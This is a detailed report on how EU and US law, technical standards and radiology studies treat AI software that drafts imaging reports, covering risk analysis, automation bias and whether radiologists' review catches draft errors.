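Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Parliament wanted to move all the listed product laws to Section B. As a compromise, the Commission must adopt acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where an AI Act requirement may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules.

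Under a transitional arrangement, notified bodies that already assess medical devices can check the AI Act requirements as part of the same assessment if the authorities have confirmed their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health. This change would not help a company that sells a drafter as a time-saver, because a drafter is itself a medical device and can be high-risk without being a component of anything.

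Products already on sale get more generous treatment. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a drafter in July 2028, it can keep selling the same product without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the foundation model would probably count. The rule spares manufacturers from recertifying old products, but it rewards companies for launching early and putting off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This deadline could matter a great deal in countries where most hospitals are public, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

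### What applies today

A manufacturer selling a drafter in December 2026 must already comply with the whole of the MDR and with parts of the AI Act.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Already in force | MDR classification, clinical evaluation, certification and follow-up after sale |
| 2 February 2025 | Manufacturers and hospitals take measures on their staff's understanding of AI; since July 2026 the law says they need not guarantee any particular level |
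| 2 August 2026 | Providers mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marking duty for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for new or significantly changed devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for all systems intended for public authorities |

The marking duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it is easy to overlook. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has issued guidelines on the transparency duties and that a voluntary code covers marking. Software that drafts a report from an image appears to be covered, since it generates new text. The Act exempts software that assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied, and an impression generator might be exempt if it only condenses the findings. The mark is meant for software to detect,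 so the patient's doctor would not necessarily see it, and it may be lost when the radiologist edits the text and sends it to another system.

### Where the supplier of the model fits

Many companies will build drafters on another firm's general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a company that has a system developed and sells it under its own name. The company that sells the drafter is therefore responsible for the finished system, even if it did not help train the model.

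The model's supplier has separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. It must generally document the model, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Meeting these duties does not make the model a medical device or show that it can read a radiograph.

From August 2028, the supplier and the drafter company will also need a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The EU rule is stronger than the FDA's suggestion of voluntary master files, though a large supplier could respond by refusing medical customers. It is hard to see how a developer that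 posts a model for anyone to download would sign an agreement with each company that uses it.

A hospital might instead repurpose a general chatbot to draft reports. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation and known failures, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Chatbot vendors can easily say this in their terms, which would leave the hospital without their help.

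The amendment leaves supervision of AI systems related to medical devices to national authorities. This applies to the drafter even if the same company makes the model, whereas the Commission's AI Office takes over supervision of many other systems whose maker also makes the model.

### Should devices have to meet both laws?

Manufacturers argue that the MDR is enough. In *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision*, the German device industry association BVMed points to the MDR's existing rules on safety, performance, notified bodies and follow-up after sale, and warns that a second set will bring duplication and conflicting obligations. In *MDR/IVDR revision*, the trade association MedTech Europe asks for AI requirements to be part of a single device assessment. The Parliament had some sympathy with this view and voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B, according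 to Medical Device Network, but the final compromise kept them in Section A.

The argument for keeping the AI Act requirements is that they address risks particular to AI. The amendment's recitals list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned on 30 September against removing medical devices from the AI Act through the reform of device law. Some of the German testing organisations that TÜV-Verband represents earn money from assessing devices, while BVMed's members would save money if there were fewer rules.

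The industry is right that there is duplication. According to the amendment's recitals, the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", yet the amendment also creates a procedure for limiting duplicate requirements. This is a reason to remove the duplicates one at a time, and the rules on risk management and quality systems are good candidates. The data rules are not, because a report-drafting model trained mostly on data from one kind of hospital may omit more findings at another, and the MDR says little about how to prevent that.

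Manufacturers have a fair complaint about timing. Once the Commission adopts its acts, the Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the Commission adopts them on the last permitted day, companies might not learn which requirements they can drop until six months before the rules apply.

### The proposal to revise the device law

A separate proposal could still take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk rules. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed broadly simplifying the MDR and moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if a further Commission act applied specific ones. A drafter would remain a regulated medical device, but the rules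 on data and logging could stop applying to it unless the Commission restored them.

The proposal would also change Rule 11, but commentators disagree about the effect. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, says the present rule leaves virtually no software in class I. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid pushing software into higher ones, and Osborne Clarke also expects lower classes for some software. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the change as modest, with almost all medical software staying in class IIa or above. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, fears in *Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics* (2026) that the new wording would systematically push software into higher classes.

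The difference matters most for impression generators. If the new rule put one in class I, its manufacturer could normally sell it without review by a notified body, and it would no longer meet the second condition for being high-risk under the AI Act. An emergency chest drafter is unlikely to be put in class I on any of these readings, because of the harm a missed pneumothorax can do.

Bitkom also wants the rule to take human oversight into account, so that software is not automatically put in a higher class when it supports a professional. This would help companies that sell report-drafting software, since their products all depend on a radiologist's review. It would also reduce scrutiny before sale by relying on that review, which may miss errors.

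Under another change, Gleiss Lutz reports, notified bodies could issue certificates without an expiry date and carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. For a drafter whose model changes several times a year, the frequency and depth of those reviews would matter more than a renewal every five years.

The proposal is some way from becoming law. A progress report by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, says the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* adds that, as of 5 June, the Council still needed more work to agree its own position. The Parliament's lead committee had a draft report by early July, which Pharma Deutschland's *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026) welcomed. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text, and they may not finish before the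 high-risk rules apply in August 2028. In RAPS's *Don't change course based on proposed MDR/IVDR reforms*, a conference speaker reminded manufacturers that "a proposal is not a law" and told them to keep working to comply with the current MDR. The same advice applies to the AI Act, although a company that follows it may spend two years preparing for requirements that the EU then withdraws.

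## What do technical standards require of the manufacturer?

Device law requires software to be safe and to perform as its manufacturer claims, but leaves most of the engineering detail to technical standards. Expert committees write these standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A company that makes report-drafting software can follow standards for its quality system, risk analysis, programming and screen design, but none of these standards limits how many pneumothoraces the software's drafts may omit.

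### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

In the US, a manufacturer may declare that its device conforms to a standard recognised by the FDA, and this can reduce the test documentation it has to submit, according to FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*. FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) explains that the agency can recognise all, part or none of a standard.

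Following a recognised standard is voluntary unless a regulation incorporates it. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* made the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the standard for quality systems, part of the binding US rules on 2 February 2026. Johner Institute points out that conformity may still not be enough for authorisation. For example, an AI drafter could meet every recognised process standard and still miss too many pneumothoraces.

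In the EU, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its device meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption starts when the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers may prove conformity by other means, according to MDCG's *Guidance on Standardisation for Medical Devices* (2024).

Many of the standards the Commission wanted for the MDR are not yet on the list of harmonised standards. Chen's *EU MDR Harmonised Standards* (2026) counted 48 of 277 on the list in January, with software life-cycle processes among those missing. MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026) put the total at 65 references in July, but the subjects it named for the latest additions, such as surgical implants and washer-disinfectors, did not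 include software. Companies still have good reason to follow the software standard, which BSI's *How Standards Become Harmonised Under EU Law* describes as recognised industry practice.

### The four main standards

| Standard | Subject | Example for a drafter |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | The company's quality management system | Record which training data and model version went into each release |
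| ISO 14971 | Identifying, estimating, controlling and monitoring risks | Work out what could happen after a draft omits a pneumothorax |
| IEC 62304 | Planning, building, testing and maintaining software | Assess an update to another company's foundation model before using it |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability, including the mistakes users are likely to make | Watch radiologists work with drafts and note which parts of the image they skip |

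IEC 62304 classifies ready-made components that were not developed for a medical device as software of unknown provenance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) recommends applying the practices for such software to language models from outside suppliers. The manufacturer should check the supplier's credibility, the model's version history and update schedule, and its tendency to hallucinate. These practices suit a database better than a foundation model, because it is much easier to specify what a database must do.

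### Guidance on AI

IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles. Most of them, such as using representative data and keeping training and test data apart, are familiar from the testing of detection software. The seventh, which is the most relevant to software that drafts reports, calls for testing "the performance of the human-AI team" in the intended setting, including the potential for overreliance. IMDRF also acknowledged that generative AI may make it fundamentally harder to demonstrate a device's performance.

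Its April 2026 draft gives more detail on human factors. The risks it lists include automation bias and verification fatigue, which a radiologist might develop after checking hundreds of correct draft reports. The draft has much less on measuring text. Its example metrics for language models are perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, and coherence, which measures whether the text is relevant and logical. The phrase "The right lung is clear" is so common that it could score well on both metrics even when the lung contains a nodule.

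In June 2026 ISO (2026) published a specification, ISO/TS 24971-2, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It covers problems such as biased training data and drift, but excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. Manufacturers of report drafters and impression generators based on such models must therefore still follow ISO 14971, but without this guidance.

ISO's final draft (2026) includes some useful advice for drafters. It recommends setting a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results cannot influence them.

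### A risk analysis for an omitted pneumothorax

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Suppose that the software omits the pneumothorax from the draft report on the man with chest pain. The manufacturer could analyse the error like this:

| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| Hazard (a potential source of harm) | A draft that omits a pneumothorax |
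| Sequence of events | The software misses a faint line at the top of the left lung, the radiologist signs without noticing, and the emergency doctor relies on the report |
| Hazardous situation (a person's exposure to the hazard) | The man goes home with an untreated pneumothorax |
| Harm | The pneumothorax grows and he struggles to breathe |
| Severity | Anything from a few more days of pain to death |

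To estimate the probability of harm, the manufacturer can split it in two:

Probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose that 2% of emergency radiographs show a pneumothorax, the software omits 10% of these, and the radiologist fails to notice 25% of the omissions. If doctors rely on every signed report, then:

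P1 = 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 50 in every 100,000 examinations

P2 depends on the severity of the harm. The figures below are invented, and a real manufacturer would need to take its own from clinical studies.

| Severity | Example | P2 | Expected cases per 100,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The pain lasts longer and he returns to hospital | 30% | 15 |
| Serious | He needs emergency treatment for a collapsed lung | 4% | 2 |
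| Fatal | He dies before he can get treatment | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The manufacturer then compares these results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 14971 requires senior management to have a policy for setting these criteria but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. One company could therefore accept a rate of two serious injuries per 100,000 examinations that another could reject.

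In this calculation, the radiologist matters as much as the software. Every figure in the last column would double if she missed 50% of the omissions instead of 25%, or if the software omitted 20% of pneumothoraces instead of 10%.

The manufacturer of report-drafting software has to repeat this analysis for every dangerous finding the software might omit and for fabricated findings that could lead to unnecessary treatment.

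### Which controls come first

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer has to reduce it. ISO 14971 sets an order of preference for the controls:

1. **Safer design.** The company could train the model on more small pneumothoraces. It could also stop the software from writing "no pneumothorax" and leave that statement to the radiologist, though this would save her less time.
2. **Protective measures.** A separate detector could check the same image and hold back any draft that disagrees with it.
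3. **Information for users.** The instructions could warn that drafts may omit small pneumothoraces, and the company could train radiologists to look for them.

The order makes sense because a better model or a second detector works even when the radiologist is tired, whereas a warning helps only if she remembers and acts on it.

Human review does not fit neatly into this order. An instruction to check the image before signing is information for users, the least preferred type of control. A manufacturer could partly justify calling review a design control, because the software cannot issue a report without a radiologist's signature. However, requiring a signature does not ensure that the radiologist has checked the image.

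The manufacturer can build part of the review into the product. For example, the software could hide its draft until the radiologist has recorded whether she sees a pneumothorax. This would count as a protective measure because she has to make her own judgement before the draft can influence it. A box to confirm that she has viewed the image would protect far less, since she can tick it without looking.

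The 2026 IMDRF draft lists human oversight as a possible control for outside models. It also allows a device's required performance to depend on the workflow, particularly on whether a later check can catch its errors. This is reasonable in principle but could become circular. The manufacturer might accept a higher omission rate because a radiologist checks every draft report, while the radiologist checks less carefully because she assumes that an authorised product rarely omits anything.

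### What evidence should a manufacturer need?

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective. When the control is human review, the key figure is the share of pneumothoraces omitted from draft reports that radiologists catch. A study can measure this only if it includes drafts that omit a pneumothorax.

A radiologist's usual accuracy is a poor guide to how often she will catch the software's omissions, because the cases the software misses tend to be hard for her too. Most of the pneumothoraces that Northwestern's drafting software missed, for example, were ones that radiologists had described as small or uncertain. Suppose that a radiologist working alone misses 10% of pneumothoraces but fails to notice 40% of those the software omits. A manufacturer that used the 10% figure would underestimate the risk of an unnoticed omission by a factor of four.

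Such a study is practical. If the software omits 10% of pneumothoraces, the company can get about 100 drafts with a real omission by running it on 1,000 radiographs from hospital archives that show a pneumothorax. The company should mix these drafts with a much larger number from ordinary cases, so that the radiologists don't expect an error in every draft.

If the radiologists caught 75 of the 100 omissions, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 66% to 82%. In the example above, that corresponds to between 1.4 and 2.7 serious injuries per 100,000 examinations, and allowing for differences between radiologists would widen the range. A cautious manufacturer would use the lower catch rate, 66%, in its risk analysis. A manufacturer without any study should not assume a particular catch rate just because the instructions require review.

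IMDRF warns that overreliance may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. The manufacturer would therefore need to measure the catch rate again after radiologists had used the software for several months.

### The European standards for the AI Act

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Their joint AI committee had 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to an information sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Three are especially relevant to a company that makes report drafters:

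| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, released for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft, released for comment in May 2026 |

Following EN 18286 probably does not yet give a manufacturer the presumption of conformity, because the standard's reference does not appear to have been published in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard after publication and only then decides whether to list its reference there. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, nevertheless calls EN 18286 a harmonised standard and dates its entry into force to 14 October.

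The standard on human oversight, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. Its catalogue entry gives a planned publication date of May 2027. That would leave manufacturers a little over a year before the high-risk rules apply to devices, and the Commission's review would take up part of that time.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC made an exception to their usual procedure that lets them skip the final vote on an AI standard if the consultation has a positive outcome, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Any comments then have to wait for the next version. Companies will get the standards sooner, but possibly with faults that someone has already pointed out.

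CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) has much in common with ISO 14971. Both define risk by probability and severity, and both include a hierarchy of controls. Like ISO 14971, the draft requires criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It goes beyond ISO 14971 by covering risks to fundamental rights, so reporting software that omits more pneumothoraces in women than in men could raise a question of discrimination as well as safety.

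### What the standards leave open

No current standard appears to specify any of the following for report drafters:

- the highest acceptable rate of omissions, for pneumothorax or any other finding
- which findings a manufacturer must test individually
- how to score free text, or how much it may vary between runs
- how many errors radiologists must catch before human review counts as an effective control

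There are good reasons not to set a single limit on omission rates in an international standard. A missed pneumothorax is more dangerous in an emergency department than in routine health screening, and any fixed limit could soon be out of date. But without a limit, two companies could follow the same standards while one company's drafter omits 2% of pneumothoraces and the other's omits 20%. A hospital could not use their declarations of conformity to distinguish the two products.

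The FDA considers recognised standards particularly useful when they cover the whole performance of a specific device, but none seems to do this for software that drafts imaging reports. A standard test method would be easier to agree on than an acceptable error rate. It could specify which dangerous findings every manufacturer must test and how graders count errors. Hospitals could then compare products while regulators decided what error rate to accept.

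## Does human review catch the errors in an AI draft?

Radiologists catch most of the errors in a report when finding errors is their only task. They catch far fewer when software gives them wrong advice during ordinary reading, especially when the software leaves something out. US and EU rules both rely on a clinician's review, but neither specifies what share of errors the review must catch.

### What Article 14 requires

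Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight and will apply to report drafters from August 2028, along with the other high-risk rules. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

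The article then lists what the system must enable the overseer to do:

| Ability | Possible meaning for a chest drafter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The radiologist knows how often drafts omit small pneumothoraces |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training or an on-screen reminder warns her against relying too much on drafts |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows which findings the software looks for, and so what "the lungs are clear" covers |
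| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can delete the draft and dictate her own report |
| Intervene or stop the system | She can halt the drafter if it starts producing nonsense |

The second point, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. A manufacturer could try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the instructions, and the article does not require evidence that the paragraph reduces errors. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the manufacturer of an AI drafting tool has no say in how many radiographs a hospital expects its radiologists to report in an hour.

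Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". The Act does not specify whether that support includes enough time to check each draft, and it leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. A radiologist clearly has the competence to check a chest report, but an emergency doctor who signs drafts at night may not. Reviewers also need authority, because a radiologist who often rejects drafts may have to answer to the manager who bought the software to save time.

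### What the FDA relies on

The FDA relies mainly on labelling. Several examples in its 2026 guidance on decision support have the same condition of professional review as the impression generator. The FDA does not ask for proof that clinicians do this review. It says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether users can review the basis for a recommendation.

The guidance divides the effects of automation bias into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). A radiologist makes the first kind by signing a draft with an invented pleural effusion, and the second by overlooking a nodule missing from the draft. The FDA also expects urgency to increase the bias, which is partly why it regulates time-critical software. Article 14 goes further and requires the provider to address automation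 bias in the product.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that the FDA cites only one paper as evidence, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. The citation is thin, but later radiology experiments support the concern about over-reliance. They provide less evidence on urgency because most took place without an emergency patient waiting.

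### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, which RSNA (2023) publicised as a warning for radiologists at every level of expertise. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

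| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures exaggerate the harm somewhat. They compare cases where the suggestion was wrong with cases where it was right, so the gap includes the help from good advice as well as the damage from bad advice. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, which is a high error rate.

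In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with commercial AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Eye-tracking showed that in those cases the readers' gaze paused slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. That change is small compared with the large loss of sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

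False alarms had no such effect. In the 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms on their own. The study was small, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that it used only one vendor's product and readers with little experience of working with AI.

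Inaccurate advice from people can mislead reviewers too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. A junior doctor's draft can presumably mislead a senior doctor in the same way, but one junior doctor drafts far fewer reports than an AI system used across a whole hospital.

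Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in the Dratsch experiment, but it may not show who benefits from AI. Yu and colleagues (2024) tested 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that the effect of AI help varied widely between them. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI did not reliably predict who would gain. A hospital therefore can't make review safe just by restricting an AI drafting tool to its senior staff.

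### Experiments with draft reports

In these experiments, the software gave a score, a category or a mark. Checking a page of text is a different task, and radiologists can do it well if they know that the text contains errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists found 89% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents found 80%.

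Radiologists were also attentive in a study by Corbière and colleagues, where they looked for planted errors in CT reports. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged only three errors in total. These counts suggest that radiologists can check text without raising many false alarms, but they don't show what share of the planted errors was caught, because some logged errors may not have been planted.

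In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers, two of them residents, reported 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard normal template or a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. Drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

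This is encouraging, but the study compared only 30 reports with 29, so it could have missed a substantial increase in errors. The screen highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether true or false. This helps a radiologist check an invented effusion, but not find an omitted nodule, because the draft doesn't mention it. The results do not show separately how many omissions the readers caught. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for an imaging AI company.

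In an eye-tracking study in Aachen, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) asked six residents and two medical students to report 35 bedside chest radiographs in three ways. The researchers measured agreement with an expert panel using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| | Free text | Blank template | Template filled in by AI |
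|---|---|---|---|
| Time per radiograph | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Rapid eye movements over the image | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Most of the time saving came from the template rather than the AI. The readers' eyes moved over the image less in the third mode than in the first, but no eye-tracking measure differed significantly between the two templates, so the study doesn't show that the AI's suggestions made them search less.

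The AI on its own scored 0.81, higher than the readers who corrected its work, so on balance their changes made the reports worse. The AI had the advantage of training on images from the same hospital, and none of the readers was a fully qualified specialist. Even so, the result shows that a reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct statements. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, calls the tendency to reject AI advice "algorithmic aversion".

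Reading times from hospitals show that radiologists hurry when AI finds nothing abnormal. In the Singapore study, radiologists using AI took a median of 12 seconds to read radiographs that the software classed as normal, and Sridharan and colleagues report that a quarter of these readings took eight seconds or less. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a separate study of 18,680 chest radiographs in which AI shortened reading from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing abnormal and did not change reading time for the other images.

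Most of the images that the software reports as normal are normal, so reviewers are largely justified in spending less time on them. But if the software misses the only abnormality on a radiograph, that radiograph is placed in the group that reviewers examine most briefly.

### How many errors get through?

A simple formula gives the number of draft errors that survive review:

Missed errors = reports × rate of serious draft errors × share the reviewer fails to catch

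*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) gives a realistic error rate for AI drafts. Radiologists found at least one critical error in 4.6% of the drafts by MAIRA-X, a research model, and in 3.0% of the original reports.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share that reviewers miss, so this example borrows from the British mammography study. In the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, readers missed about 29% of the cancers when they worked alone and 61% when they used the AI. Treating each faulty draft as one error:

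| Situation | Faulty drafts in 10,000 | Share missed | Errors in signed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present drafter, careful review | 460 | 29% | 133 |
| Drafter with half the errors, equally careful review | 230 | 29% | 67 |
| Drafter with half the errors, less careful review | 230 | 61% | 140 |

The drafter in the last row has half the error rate of the drafter in the first, but slightly more errors reach patients because the share that reviewers miss more than doubles. This happens whenever the share missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

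Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve. A radiologist would meet a faulty draft about once in 22 reports with the first drafter and once in 43 with the second, which gives her less reason for suspicion. The remaining errors are also likely to be the subtle ones. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health care professionals who use generative AI for documentation, respondents said they checked about 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had already seen errors checked more, so users of a better drafter may check less because they see fewer errors.

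Radiologists' behaviour can also change within a single study. In the second study by Hong and co-authors, the share of drafts that radiologists left unedited rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business. This rise could reflect either confidence or inattention.

The formula leaves out errors that the reviewer adds, as the readers in Aachen apparently did. It also treats all errors as equally easy to catch.

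### Can better design strengthen review?

If the radiologist reads the image before she sees the draft, the draft can't influence her first search. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a test of a similar idea by Pesapane and colleagues, with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw the AI's suggestion first, and still changed a correct rating to a wrong one in 33.9% when they read the image first.

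Reading the images before seeing the AI draft barely helped radiologists catch its errors. It could work better when the draft omits a finding, because a radiologist who had already recorded a pneumothorax, for example, would have to delete it to repeat the omission. These studies did not test this, and a full first reading would take up much of the time that a draft saves.

**Linking sentences to the image.** AI drafting software could show which part of the image led to each sentence. The closest evidence is on heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software. In the Pesapane study, both error rates roughly halved with heatmaps, to 17.8% and 17.2%, but the heatmap session came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were 61.7% accurate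 with a biased model and 63.9% accurate when it also gave explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Links would probably help most with fabricated findings, because an omitted nodule has no sentence to link. They might make omissions harder to catch. An eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* found that radiologists with AI spent more time on marked areas and less on the rest of the breast.

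Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. None of these experiments tested this with draft reports, but the British results give some indirect support. If readers reject false alarms more easily than they notice omissions, the AI should write "possible small left apical pneumothorax" instead of leaving out a doubtful finding. Reviewing these extra findings would probably take longer, since readers in the British study spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Radiologists may also learn to ignore the word "possible" if it appears in every draft.

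Airport security systems occasionally show screeners images of fake weapons to test their attention. A drafting system could test radiologists in the same way by removing a real finding from a few drafts. If the radiologist didn't put the finding back, the system would alert her before the report became final. This would measure, in ordinary work, the catch rate used in the formula, which laboratory studies can't do.

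The experiments show that planted errors can measure a reviewer's performance, but they don't test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert. Hospitals should be careful about judging individual radiologists this way, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a radiologist caught 15 of 20 planted omissions, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would run from 53% to 89%. The system must also reliably keep planted errors out of patients' records.

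**Limiting reading speed** has the weakest support, because none of these studies tested it. A ten-second minimum would have affected more than a quarter of the radiographs classed as normal in Singapore, but a radiologist can wait ten seconds without searching the lungs. In Aachen, the fastest reading mode was also the most accurate. Reading times are more useful for choosing which reports to audit, such as those signed within a few seconds.

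A more radical option is to drop the AI draft and have software check the radiologist's own report. RSNA describes CoRaX, a research system that uses the radiologist's gaze and finished report to alert her only when she seems to have missed something. The software doesn't influence her initial search, but she has to write the report herself. The developers tested CoRaX on simulated misses, so its effect in clinical practice is unknown.

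### Is review an adequate safeguard?

The best evidence that human review catches errors in AI drafts comes from live patient care. The Northwestern study found no loss of accuracy when radiologists used drafts. Bai and colleagues found that junior radiologists' reports agreed slightly better with the reference when they used drafts (4.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.14 without drafts).

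Supporters can also point out that review does not have to be perfect. On the MAIRA-X figures, unaided radiologists would produce 300 reports with a critical error in every 10,000. Reviewers would match that if they caught 35% of the 460 faulty drafts and added no errors. Even the 39% catch rate in the British study would be just enough, though it would leave little room for errors the reviewers introduced.

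Clinicians have a good record of catching errors in some other kinds of draft. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed the one fabricated passage that an audit had found; the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in. But a doctor checking a note about her own patient already knows much of what happened, while a radiologist has to find out what is on the image.

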